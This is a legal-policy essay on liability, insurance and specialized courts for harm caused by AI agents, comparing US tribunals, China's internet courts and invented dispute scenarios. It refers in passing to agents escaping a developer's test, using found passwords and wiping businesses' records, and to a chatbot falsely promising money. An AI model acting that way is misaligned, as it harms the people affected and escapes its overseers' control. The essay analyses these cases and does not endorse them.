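An agent without an identifiable owner could become a kind of corporation. It would need assets or insurance before it could use the open internet. A victim would then have a named defendant with some money and presumably a home state whose courts could hear the case. Boddy and co-authors suggest that ownerless agents might register voluntarily to get access to the network.

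The main weakness of registration is that it depends on keeping unregistered agents off the internet, which would require checking every connection in every country and telling agents apart from people. OpenAI could not keep even its own test agents off the internet. The most dangerous agents would also be the least likely to register. An agent that can steal a password could probably steal another agent's registration too, and the victim would then sue the wrong company.

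Incorporation could also make some victims worse off. A company that wanted to avoid liability could hide its connection to an agent and let the agent register with the minimum insurance. Taxi owners in New York once did something similar openly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a cab sued an owner who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance per cab. New York's highest court held that carrying only the minimum insurance did not by itself make the owner personally liable. If agents had to carry $100,000 of insurance, an agent that damaged two shops like the one in Texas would leave $80,000 unpaid.

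The strict-liability model bill is incompatible with this part of the plan because it provides that an AI model can't own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. But much of the plan could work without turning agents into corporations. A state could require an ordinary company to register each agent, insure it and answer for it in court, and could make the people behind the company liable for whatever the insurance did not cover. Victims of unregistered agents would still have to rely on a no-fault fund.

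## Proposals for a specialized AI tribunal

The liability proposals would leave victims' claims to existing courts, but some people would rather create a new body with expertise in AI. In *Law at the speed of innovation* (2025), US Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell argues that AI changes faster than courts and legislatures can respond. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, the states have passed a patchwork of laws, and the lawsuits that could settle the rules are moving slowly through backlogged courts. Generalist judges cannot study every new technology in detail. Members of a specialized tribunal would learn how AI systems work and where they fail. They could decide disputes as they arose, which might spare Congress from writing broad rules in advance.

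She doesn't think every dispute involving AI needs this expertise. The expertise would matter most in disputes over limits on how people develop, deploy and use AI. A claim over a box of eggs could stay with the existing courts and tribunals.

Dominguez Braswell argues more convincingly for a specialized tribunal's expertise than for its speed. The vaccine court has specialized judges and a statutory deadline of 240 days, but its decisions take two to three years. She offers three models to start a discussion and says little about who would appoint the members or what the losing side could appeal. Existing bodies of each kind give a fair idea of how appointments and appeals would work.

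### A commission that reviews a regulator's penalties

The first model is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress created in 1970. When OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, cites an employer, the employer can contest the citation before one of the commission's administrative law judges. The commission is independent of OSHA, and its judges do not write or enforce the safety rules.

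The president appoints three commissioners for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and the chairman appoints the judges. Any commissioner can order a review of a judge's decision. The losing side can then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The commission depends on the president and the Senate to fill its seats. It lost its quorum in April 2023, and all three seats were empty when Dominguez Braswell's article appeared in September 2025.

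A specialized AI tribunal would suit disputes between a developer and a regulator. If an AI safety agency fined OpenAI for restarting its tests after the July 5 security incident, OpenAI could contest the fine before the tribunal. But no US agency appears to have the kind of power over AI tests that OSHA has over workplaces, so Congress would have to create both the regulator and the tribunal.

The Texas shop would get nothing from such a commission. The workplace-safety commission doesn't compensate injured workers, and a worker whose complaint OSHA rejects can't take it there. The US Commerce Court had a similar imbalance. Dominguez Braswell raises a different doubt, that AI may be too broad for a structure built around one agency.

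### A tribunal that both sides choose

Under the second model, a tribunal would hear private disputes if both sides agreed to use it. Federal magistrate judges, such as Dominguez Braswell, already work partly this way. The life-tenured judges of a federal district appoint them for eight-year terms. If both sides consent, a magistrate judge can run an entire civil trial, including a jury trial, and appeals go to the regular federal appeals court. A district could train one or two magistrate judges in AI and offer them to litigants, probably without any new law.

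JAMS, a large private arbitration provider in the US, published rules for AI disputes in 2024 under which experts inspect the disputed AI system in a secure setting, so the other side never gets a copy. The two sides usually pick the arbitrators. A court can set aside an award for fraud or obvious bias, but normally not because the arbitrators misread the law or the system's logs.

A private AI tribunal that requires both sides' consent would suit two companies that want to keep their technical details confidential. Suppose the marketing company pays the shop $90,000 and wants the developer to reimburse it. Both companies can afford lawyers, and neither needs a public precedent. The tribunal would suit the shop's own claim less well. After the damage, the developer will agree to the tribunal only if it expects to do at least as well there as in court. If the developer gets agreement in advance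 through its terms of service, the tribunal becomes another kind of forced arbitration.

An AI tribunal with government judges would probably have to hold open hearings, which would remove one of the main reasons for companies to choose it. In 2009 Delaware let the judges of its business court arbitrate large commercial disputes in secret, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the secrecy violated the public's right to attend.

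### A panel that answers technical questions

Under the third model, an ordinary court would send a technical question to the tribunal and receive a non-binding answer. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the judge could have asked which company's servers contacted Amazon's. In the Texas case, the judge could ask whether the log shows the agent departing from its instructions.

Federal judges can already appoint neutral experts. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that the implants caused disease. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show a link. A permanent panel could be quicker, because judges would not have to recruit experts for each case.

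The panel would have no formal power, but its membership would matter greatly because jurors tend to trust a neutral expert. Many of the people who know the most about a developer's agents work for that developer or one of its rivals. Senior judges could choose the members and require them to disclose their financial ties. Neither side could appeal the panel's answer directly, but each could challenge it at trial and could appeal the final judgment if the judge had relied on the answer improperly.

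### What the Constitution allows

Two parts of the US Constitution limit new federal tribunals. Article III gives the judicial power of the United States to judges with life tenure and protected pay. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal suits of the kind common-law courts traditionally heard, which includes most claims for damages. Both have an exception for "public rights", a vague category that covers matters such as taxes, immigration and government benefits. The vaccine court fits this exception fairly well because claimants there seek money from a government fund, but the shop's negligence claim does not, because the shop seeks money from another private company.

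The main recent obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused George Jarkesy of fraud, had one of its own judges hear the case, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud and the fine was a punishment. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *In SEC v. Jarkesy, the Supreme Court Restored Core 7th Amendment Protections* quotes the line that Congress cannot "conjure away the Seventh Amendment" by moving traditional claims to an agency.

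The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed the workplace-safety commission to impose fines without a jury. It reasoned that Congress had created new safety duties with no counterpart in the common law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, criticized *Atlas Roofing* more directly, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A commission on the first model would have to concentrate on new technical duties to fit within *Atlas Roofing*. A fine for failing to report an agent's escape within a day would probably qualify, but a fine for carelessly letting an agent wreck a shop's records looks like a common-law negligence claim.

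Congress could also let an AI commission impose fines without a jury, on the same terms as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had fined AT&T and Verizon more than $100 million in total over their handling of customers' location data, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the agency could issue such fines without a jury. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), this is allowed if the company owes nothing until a jury has heard the case afresh. But a rich developer could refuse to pay and wait for the trial, so the commission would save little time in the largest cases.

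A specialized tribunal could order developers to change their conduct more easily than it could fine them, because the right to a jury trial doesn't normally cover such orders. The Federal Trade Commission already issues them after hearings before an in-house judge. A commission that could order a developer to cut its test agents off from the internet would provide much of what the two San Francisco plaintiffs want.

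It is less clear how independent the tribunal's judges could be. According to SCOTUSblog, the lower court in Jarkesy's case also found it unconstitutional for Congress to limit the president's power to remove the SEC's judges. The Supreme Court did not decide that question. If the president can freely dismiss a tribunal's judges, both developers and their critics have a reason to lobby the White House about pending cases.

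Genuine consent solves most of the second model's constitutional problems. In 2015 the Supreme Court let bankruptcy judges, who lack life tenure, decide claims that would otherwise need a life-tenured judge, as long as both sides knowingly and voluntarily agree. Clicking to accept an agent's terms of service might not meet that standard.

The third model is the safest. In 1920 the Supreme Court let a trial judge appoint an auditor whose findings went to the jury as evidence. The ruling in *FCC v. AT&T* rests on a similar idea, because the agency's findings of fact were not conclusive (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, 2026).

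States have more freedom than the federal government to create an AI tribunal. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts, and state judges don't need life tenure, though most state constitutions contain their own jury right. A state could probably copy British Columbia's small-claims tribunal if it allowed a dissatisfied party a new trial in an ordinary court.

### Rulings that would train AI systems

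Other proposals would use a tribunal's decisions to shape AI systems before they cause harm. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes a convention in which countries would list rights that protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property. Developers would then train AI systems to predict which actions a tribunal would condemn and to avoid those actions, so few disputes would reach the tribunal.

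In Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, national or EU courts would deal with companies first, because international bodies have little power to enforce their rulings. Europe could set up a specialized body for these cases. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against governments. A new international agency, with its own monitoring and adjudicators, would step in when a country broke the convention or failed to protect people. The proposal leaves the design of these institutions, including appointments, to later work.

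Their plan is mostly about which conduct to forbid. It would be awkward for compensation because they would let the tribunal revise its judgments later, with better tools, in case a very capable AI system had deceived it. That makes sense for evaluating an AI system's behavior, but the Texas shop needs a final judgment it can collect. They also concede that governments might weaken the convention during negotiations or ignore it afterwards.

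An article in Lawfare recommends that leading AI labs build an internal court to interpret the ambiguous rules their models follow. Its rulings would accumulate into a kind of common law. A lab could do this without waiting for legislation. The shop could not rely on an internal court for compensation, since the developer would control it, but the rulings might still help the shop in an ordinary lawsuit. If the court had decided that agents must not use passwords they find, and the developer had not acted on that ruling, the shop would have good evidence of carelessness.

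### China's internet courts

China already has specialized courts for online disputes. The first opened in Hangzhou on August 18, 2017, and courts in Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018, according to Lin, in *China's Three Internet Courts*. People file claims, submit evidence and attend hearings online.

The Hangzhou court received 12,074 cases in its first year and concluded 10,391. Cases it tried online took an average of 38 days from filing to conclusion, and hearings averaged 28 minutes, according to China Justice Observer's *China Establishes Three Internet Courts to Try Internet-Related Cases Online* (2018). The Beijing court had concluded more than 245,000 cases by September 2025, and its AI caseload was growing rapidly, as Cao (2025) reports in *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing*.

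China's internet courts are much faster than the American courts handling AI cases, but the comparison is unfair because a large share of Hangzhou's early cases were online shopping disputes, in which most of the evidence was already digital. The speed may be due more to simple facts and online hearings than to the judges' expertise.

In November 2025 China's top court, the Supreme People's Court, changed what the internet courts hear. It wanted them to take new and complex disputes and sent more familiar ones back to ordinary courts. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025) includes a translation of the new rules. The rules have no category for AI, although WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes them as covering disputes over AI algorithms. Disputes over AI agents would probably divide like this:

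| What the agent does | Likely court |
|---|---|
| Copies or wipes a company's online data | Internet court |
| Leaks someone's personal information | Internet court |
| Places a wrong order on a shopping platform | Internet court |
| Posts a false accusation about someone | Ordinary court |
| Causes an injury because of a defect, after its user bought it on a shopping platform | Ordinary court |

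An agent that stole a shop's customer list and then posted lies about the owner could lead to claims in both. Each internet court also covers only its own city, and appeals usually go to ordinary intermediate courts. One advantage of the system is that the Supreme People's Court can move a category of cases out by changing its own rules once the law on it has settled, whereas Congress would normally have to amend a statute.

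Technology companies have been involved with these courts from the start. Caixin Global's *In a First in China, a Court Will Handle Proceedings* (2017) reports that on the Hangzhou court's opening day, nearly 70 percent of its upcoming trials involved Alibaba, the e-commerce company based in the city, or its affiliates. The company Gongdao supplied the court's technology, with investment from a company controlled by the city government and technical support from Alibaba. China Justice Observer reports public doubts about the court's independence but cites no case that the court decided wrongly in Alibaba's favor. In 2018 the court ruled for Taobao, an Alibaba business, against a company that had resold Taobao's data, but a neutral court might well have ruled the same way.

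An American AI tribunal would also repeatedly hear cases against the same few developers, but it could at least avoid storing its evidence on software made by one of them.

### A chatbot's false answer in Hangzhou

In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a Chinese university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final because neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

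Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the court's reasoning. The chatbot was not a legal person and could not make a binding promise, and the developer had not authorized it to make one. The court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm. He showed no harm, because the false answer hadn't affected any later decision. The court added that strict liability could hinder innovation.

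Air Canada lost a case over a similar chatbot mistake in British Columbia, but the customer, Jake Moffatt, had bought tickets because of what the chatbot wrote. The Hangzhou user would probably have lost in many ordinary courts too. The Hangzhou ruling is of limited help to developers of agents, because a person who gives an agent a card and permission to buy has authorized it to make contracts, at least within limits.

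Ordinary German courts have dealt with comparable questions without special training in AI. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that a higher regional court in Hamm held two doctors responsible for their company chatbot's false claims about medical specialists and rejected their argument that the chatbot was a third party.

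China relies on ordinary courts to decide many AI disputes. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on these disputes for courts across the country. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, claimants must normally prove fault, and judges should consider how autonomous the AI system was and how well the parties could foresee and control the risk. In copyright cases, a developer may have to produce its training records. The guidance applies existing law and does not create a separate code for AI.

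### The case for ordinary courts

Several American scholars would also leave AI disputes to ordinary judges. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and contracts can usually absorb a new technology. When elevators were new, courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care, which still works. Legislatures added detailed statutes that became outdated. Minnesota, for instance, required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

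Dickinson accepts that AI can make fault hard to find, for example when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. But courts can presume carelessness if an accident is of a kind that normally happens only when someone was careless. A federal judge let the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software bug. The Texas shop could argue that an agent collecting product listings does not normally wipe a stranger's records unless someone was careless.

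He mainly criticizes technology-specific statutes and agencies, which he expects large technology companies to influence and which he thinks will soon be out of date. A tribunal that applied general negligence law would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need a statutory definition of AI, and developers would have good reason to lobby over its members. Dominguez Braswell and Dickinson agree that deciding real cases is often better than writing broad rules in advance, but they disagree about whether the judges need special knowledge.

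Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability*, a forthcoming law review article, that tort law can handle many AI cases with little change. They say the common objection that nobody can see how an AI system reaches a decision doesn't matter for many legal tests. A court can ask whether the developer acted reasonably or whether the design was defective, and neither question depends on anyone's state of mind. This is a good answer for the shop's negligence claim but a weaker one for the nonprofit's hacking claims against OpenAI, which require proof of knowledge.

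However, they do not think one general rule will suit all AI. They would use negligence for some harms, product liability or strict liability for others, and legislation for the rest. Their argument supports ordinary courts better than it supports Dickinson's preference for leaving the law alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would have judges extend negligence law to some economic losses when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help a business whose loss is purely financial.

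Cost is still the main weakness of ordinary courts for a claim the size of the shop's. A publicly funded technical panel could help, because the shop might no longer have to pay its own expert to interpret the agent's log.

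## What the cases share and three ways to divide jurisdiction

The forums in the earlier cases differ in many ways besides their judges' expertise. Nine of them are listed below, with the features most likely to affect who gets a hearing and who wins.

| Forum | Who chooses the deciders | Who appears repeatedly | Exclusive? | Boundary | Who pays a winner | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
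| US Commerce Court | President and Senate, later the Chief Justice | Railroads and their regulator | Yes | Orders that required something | Nobody, because it ruled on orders | Shippers whose complaints the regulator had rejected |
| Federal Circuit | President and Senate | Technology companies on both sides | Nearly, for patent appeals | Claims that arise under patent law | The losing company | Related state-law claims, which state courts hear |
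| Patent trials in Marshall and Waco | President and Senate, but owners could pick the judge | Patent owners and technology companies | No | Venue rules | The infringer | Very little |
| Vaccine court | Judges of the Court of Federal Claims | The health department and specialist lawyers | Yes, at first | Listed vaccines and a deadline | A fund financed by a tax on doses | Covid vaccines, late claims |
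| Nuclear claims | President and Senate | Operators and insurers, but rarely | Nearly | A "nuclear incident" | The plant's insurance, then all reactor owners | In some regions, contamination without proven damage |
| San Francisco Superior Court | Governor and voters | AI developers | No | A link to California, and standing | The defendant | Losses of victims who don't sue |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Provincial government | Consumer businesses | Largely | C$5,000 for small claims | The business | Larger claims, which courts hear |
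| Hangzhou Internet Court | City legislature | Alibaba | Yes, within the city | A list of online disputes | The losing party | Unlisted disputes, which ordinary courts hear |
| US federal courts with foreign victims | President and Senate | Multinational companies | No | The judge's view of convenience | The defendant | Victims whose home courts offer little |

### Where capture and gaps appeared

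None of these forums has a clear record of capture by an industry. The strongest evidence of capture in the earlier cases comes from immigration adjudication, where the government was the favored party and the Attorney General removed members of the appeals board. The closest parallels in the table are Marshall and Waco, where patent owners could pick their judge, and the vaccine court, where the health secretary is the defendant in every case and also writes the list of presumed injuries. In each, someone with a stake in the result could choose who decided it or change what a claimant had to prove.

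Exclusive jurisdiction is a poor predictor of bias. The court in Marshall had no monopoly, yet it became friendly to patent owners while competing for their cases. Nuclear claims go almost entirely to one court per accident, and there is no sign that operators have captured any of those courts. This is probably partly because nobody knows where the next accident will happen, so operators have no particular judge to cultivate.

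Exclusive jurisdiction matters more for gaps. People who miss the vaccine court's deadline cannot sue the manufacturer anywhere else, and in the Fifth Circuit a claim that falls short of a nuclear incident fails under state law too. Vernon Minton's malpractice claim against his patent lawyers also fell outside a special jurisdiction, but he could still sue in state court. No forum had exclusive jurisdiction over the Bhopal victims' claims, but they still lost a usable remedy because a New York judge could dismiss their case before anyone knew whether India's courts would provide one. A gap can open whenever a forum may refuse a claim and nobody has to ensure that another will hear it.

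Concentrating cases also doesn't guarantee uniform law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle whether state law or federal safety regulations set the standard of care in nuclear cases. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026), the Eighth Circuit lets claimants rely on state law, while five other appeals courts treat the federal regulations as the only standard. Two identical accidents in different regions could end differently, even though a single court would handle all the claims from each accident.

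### What Baum's findings add

These patterns come from very few cases. All four of the older experiments are American, and failed courts attract more attention than those that run smoothly. The US Tax Court and the Court of International Trade have also heard narrow ranges of cases for decades, and including them might change the patterns. The features were also introduced together. For example, Congress gave the vaccine program new judges, a new test and a new source of money at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

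Baum looked at a much wider range of courts and still calls the systematic evidence on their performance "fairly slim". He finds that specialization has no uniform effect, and even effects that look nearly certain in theory may not appear. Congress created many of the specialized federal courts mainly to protect the government's interests in litigation. Presidents could have filled them with sympathetic judges but seldom did, apparently because officials thought the courts unimportant and used the posts as political rewards. The Reagan and first Bush administrations did choose conservatives for the court that hears money claims against the government, and those judges were inclined to favor property owners who sued.

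Officials would be less likely to treat an AI court as unimportant. According to Jotwell's review of Baum's later book, Baum concludes that an interest in shaping judicial policy has been the main motive for creating specialized courts. It would therefore be worth knowing who is lobbying for an AI court and what they expect it to decide. In *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law*, Oldfather considers the effects of specialization more complex and contingent than most earlier writers assumed.

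Baum's account does help to estimate the risk of capture, because he argues that it depends on one side's influence on a court relative to the other side's. Technology companies' influence on the Federal Circuit partly cancels out because they appear on both sides. In an AI court, the same few developers would repeatedly face claimants who mostly appear once. Claimants' lawyers could become repeat players too, as they have in the vaccine court, but that would only partly restore the balance.

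He also suggests that expertise helps most with cases of middling difficulty. A specialist has no advantage in very easy cases, and practice doesn't help much with some hard questions, such as whether a witness is lying. A dispute over an unwanted box of eggs is easy. Reading an agent's log is probably of middling difficulty, so training would help. Deciding whether OpenAI's employees knew what their agents were doing depends largely on witnesses and internal messages, which a judge who understands neural networks is no better at assessing.

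*Relationship–Specific Capital in Public Decision-Making* (Immordino, Oliviero and Vasca, 2026) measures one benefit of lawyers' familiarity with judges. It uses more than 245,000 cases that Italy's highest court of appeal decided from 2017 to 2022, and counts how often each lawyer had already appeared before the same presiding judge and the same drafting judge. It compares lawyers within the same case and allows for lasting differences in their ability. A lawyer with one standard deviation more of this shared history had a 5 to 7 percent higher chance of complete victory, relative to the average. If the average chance were 40 percent, this lawyer's would be about 42 or 43 percent.

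That is a modest advantage, and it need not involve favoritism. In a survey with more than 2,500 complete responses, lawyers thought the most likely explanation was that advocates learn how particular judges approach a case. But a developer's lawyers would learn this quickly in a small AI court, while the lawyer for the Texas shop whose records an agent overwrote might appear there only once.

### Three divisions of the work

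Lawmakers could leave all claims over AI agents with the ordinary courts. State and federal judges would hear them under existing rules, and one judge would take charge of related cases, as in California's ChatGPT suits. This requires no new institution and no legal definition of an AI agent.

Alternatively, Congress could create one federal court with exclusive jurisdiction over claims for harm by AI agents. Its judges would need life tenure, and claimants seeking ordinary damages would have a right to a jury. Congress would also have to create a federal claim or declare that state-law claims "arise under" a federal act, as it did for claims from nuclear accidents.

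A single AI court would give parties a reason to dispute the definition of an agent. Texas opened a specialized business court in 2024, and *A Year in Review*, an article by the Texas law firm Lloyd Gosselink, reports that litigants are already writing their claims to get into it or stay out of it. A lawyer for the shop who preferred a local jury would call the product "defective software" in the complaint. The developer would reply that the software was an agent, and the parties would spend months on that question before discussing the missing records.

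The third option is to split cases by size. In the version tested here, states run online tribunals for claims of up to $10,000, and a dissatisfied party can have a new trial in an ordinary court. Ordinary courts hear injury claims and all other claims above that limit. If people file 50 lawsuits over the same model within a month, not counting small claims, one federal court takes them all. Large developers finance an insurance pool, which pays when losses from a catastrophe exceed the responsible developer's own coverage. Any claim a special forum refuses goes to an ordinary court and keeps its original filing date.

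### Four invented disputes

The following disputes and all their figures are invented:

- A user tells an agent to find a used bicycle for under $300. It buys one for $900, and the shop won't take it back.
- A pharmacy's agent sends a patient the wrong drug, and she loses most of her sight. She claims $2 million.
- Agents escape from a California developer's test and damage the computers of 40 businesses, 25 in the United States and 15 in five other countries. Ten businesses lose $500,000 each and thirty lose $30,000 each, for a total of $5.9 million.
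- Someone rents servers under a false name, starts an agent and abandons it. The agent deletes a dental practice's records, at a cost of $60,000.

For each dispute, the table gives the forum that would hear it, the claimants' likely spending on fees, lawyers and experts, and that spending as a share of the claim.

| Dispute | Ordinary courts | One AI court | Split by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 purchase | Small-claims court, $225 (25%) | AI court, $5,400 (600%) | Online tribunal, $125 (14%) |
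| $2 million injury | State court, $400,000 (20%) | AI court, $350,000 (18%) | State court, $400,000 (20%) |
| $5.9 million intrusion | California state court, $1.2 million (20%) | AI court, $900,000 (15%) | California state court, $1.2 million (20%) |
| $60,000 of damage, no known owner | State court, $15,000 (25%) | AI court, $12,000 (20%) | State court, $15,000 (25%) |

#### The $900 bicycle

However jurisdiction is divided, the user would probably start with a card dispute, which is usually free. If that failed, a small-claims court might charge $75, and half a day away from work might cost the user another $150. The AI court might charge $400 to file, and a lawyer might cost $5,000. The user could appear without a lawyer, but the filing fee would still be nearly half the claim. Most people would give up, so giving the AI court exclusive jurisdiction would take away the practical way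 they now have to recover their money.

The AI court could open a cheap branch for small claims, but that branch would be an online tribunal, and there would be little reason to make it part of a federal court.

An online tribunal could decide the case from the user's instructions and the receipt. The main obstacle would be the arbitration clause in the developer's terms. Many such clauses let consumers go to small-claims court, but a developer could argue that a new online tribunal doesn't count as one. The tribunal should publish its decisions, as British Columbia's does, so that people can see repeated mistakes by the same agent.

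#### The blinded patient

The hardest question in the patient's case may be medical. Her lawyers have to show that the wrong drug, rather than her existing illness, damaged her sight. Judges who specialize in AI would have no advantage on that question, though they might understand the agent's log sooner and save her some of the cost of a software expert.

She may also want to bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor whose unclear prescription the agent misread. If the AI court can't hear that claim, she needs two trials, and the defendant in each can blame the party who isn't there. If it can, judges chosen for their knowledge of AI will decide how carefully doctors should write prescriptions.

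A state court can hear both claims together, but it is slow. California's coordinated social-media suits took more than three years to reach a jury. Juries in different states might also disagree about whether the same agent was defective, but that seems a smaller problem than splitting one patient's claims between two courts. Dividing cases by size sends the patient to the same state court, so it makes no difference to her.

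#### The 40 businesses

All 40 businesses could sue the developer in California, where it is at home. Suppose suing alone costs a business $200,000, so only the ten large victims would consider it. If all 40 join a coordinated group and split $1.2 million in costs in proportion to their losses, a business that lost $30,000 pays about $6,100, and its claim becomes worth bringing.

Coordination would still not cover every business. A business that sued in federal court or in its own country would be outside the California group. The developer could also ask the judge to decline the 15 foreign businesses' cases so that they would have to sue in their own countries. Its argument would be weaker than Union Carbide's in the Bhopal case, because the test took place in California and most of the evidence is there. Businesses that never learn who broke in would get nothing.

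The AI court does best here. It would bring all the American lawsuits together, including those that California cannot take from the federal courts, and its judges could use what they had learned from earlier intrusions. But US courts normally presume that an act of Congress covers only events inside the country. If the statute didn't mention foreign victims, the new federal claim might not cover the 15 businesses, and the developer could argue that the same statute had ended their state-law claims.

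The split by size doesn't improve on the ordinary courts here, because 40 lawsuits fall short of the 50 that would send the cases to one federal court. Parties and their lawyers could also manipulate any fixed threshold. A developer that expected 55 lawsuits could settle six quickly, and lawyers who wanted the federal court could recruit a few victims with trivial losses. Federal judges should therefore be able to combine cases below the threshold if the developer or a victim asks.

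With ten more victims, the cases would go to one federal court, but they might not be resolved faster. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* credits the single court for nuclear claims with "expediting payments", but the Rocky Flats landowners waited 26 years even though their case was in a single federal court.

#### The agent nobody owns

Changing the forum makes almost no difference in the dental practice's case, because no court can make a defendant pay if nobody can find them. The practice could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to make the hosting company reveal who paid for the servers. That search would cost $15,000 and produce only a false name and a prepaid card. With an expert judge, the practice might spend $12,000 to get the same result.

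The practice needs someone to pay for its loss. Britain's motor insurers jointly fund a bureau that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and the AI insurance pool could do the same for victims of untraced agents. Applying might cost the practice $3,000, or 5 percent of its loss, mostly for an expert to confirm that the intruder was an agent. The pool would probably need a cap on each payment and a rule excluding damage caused by a claimant's own agent. The version of the pool tested here pays only after catastrophes, so it would not compensate the practice.

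### Random assignment and its limits

Random assignment would stop claimants from picking a friendly judge, but the rule has to cover related cases too. Judge Albright was receiving more than 90 percent of the Western District of Texas's patent cases before the district began assigning Waco's patent cases at random in July 2022. In the first full month afterwards he still received 38 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*. An equal division among twelve judges would have given him about 8 percent. Many of the new cases went to him because they resembled ones he already had, as Gugliuzza explains in Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized*.

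AI cases would make this harder. One judge should hear all forty lawsuits over one intrusion, because separating them would waste the $1.2 million that the victims could otherwise share. A workable rule would assign the first lawsuit to a random judge, who would also hear any later suits over the same incident. Suits over a different incident would go to a newly drawn judge, even if the developer was the same.

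Gugliuzza and Anderson want Congress to require some random assignment in every federal trial court. The federal judiciary's policymaking body issued voluntary guidance recommending random assignment in 2024, but the judges of the Northern District of Texas, which had attracted many politically charged cases, did not adopt it. Gugliuzza and Anderson also propose that lawyers from both sides sit on committees that advise each court on its procedures, because the judges in east Texas attracted patent owners largely through scheduling and discovery rules.

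Random assignment would protect claimants less in a court with only five judges, because the developers' lawyers would soon know all five. Financial conflicts would also be harder to manage. Judge Gilstrap presided over about 130 cases involving companies in which he or his family held stock, though Gugliuzza and Anderson doubt that this explains why he sought patent cases, since the large companies kept trying to leave his court. A judge on an AI court who owned shares in one big developer might have to step aside from a fifth of its cases, so it would be simpler to ban judges from owning such shares.

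### Mixed dockets and borrowed judges

If judges hear AI cases alongside other work, whoever appoints them has to consider more than their views on AI. Baum makes this point about a proposal to send immigration appeals to the Federal Circuit, where officials would have had to weigh a candidate's views on immigration against their views on patents. A mixed docket would also give judges regular contact with parties that have no stake in AI.

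Judges can undo some of this by specializing informally. *Can There Be Too Much Specialization?* studied Federal Circuit opinions from 2004 to 2018 and found that particular judges regularly wrote the opinions in particular fields, a practice that may have led to several heavily criticized rulings. *Opinion Specialization* found the same practice in the ordinary federal appeals courts between 1995 and 2005 but argues that it is beneficial because it may offer many of the advantages of a specialized court without the drawbacks.

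The difference between the two courts may explain the disagreement. If an informal expert on one regional appeals court makes a mistake, other regions can decide the question differently. The Federal Circuit has no such counterpart for patent appeals, and an exclusive AI court of appeals wouldn't either. Informal expertise within the ordinary courts therefore seems the safer way to get judges who understand agents.

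Congress could also staff an AI court with judges on loan from other federal courts, as it does for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They would return to their usual work after a year or two, so developers would have less time to win their favor. But whoever chooses the judges could favor one party, and Baum cites evidence that Chief Justices Burger and Rehnquist favored Republican appointees when they filled such courts. A random draw from volunteers would avoid that. When Congress created the Commerce Court, it required the five new judges to come from different circuits, which at least prevented one region from dominating.

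Gugliuzza and Anderson also suggest a specialized trial court for patents that would operate alongside the ordinary ones. Claimants could file there, and defendants would have some right to move the case out. A court that favored either side would lose cases, because claimants would file elsewhere or defendants would leave. In AI cases, defendants should be able to move only to an ordinary court in the same region. If a developer could choose any court in the country, it would have another way to shop for a judge.

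### Scheduled reviews and a way back

Some flaws appear only after years of cases, so lawmakers should schedule reviews from the start. The Price-Anderson Act does this better than the vaccine program. Congress first gave the act a ten-year term and has had to renew it several times. It has also received several reports on the act since 1957, including one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that lists the lawsuits, their results and the insurers' claims history. The vaccine program has no expiry date, and Congress has never raised its cap on compensation for pain and suffering.

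Renewal dates work only if they are reasonably close together. Congress last extended the nuclear act in 2024, until the end of 2065. An AI forum would need a review about every three years, because the products in its cases may be obsolete within that time. The reviewers should count how often each kind of party wins, how long cases take and how many judgments go unpaid. They should also track whether other courts hear the claims that the forum refuses.

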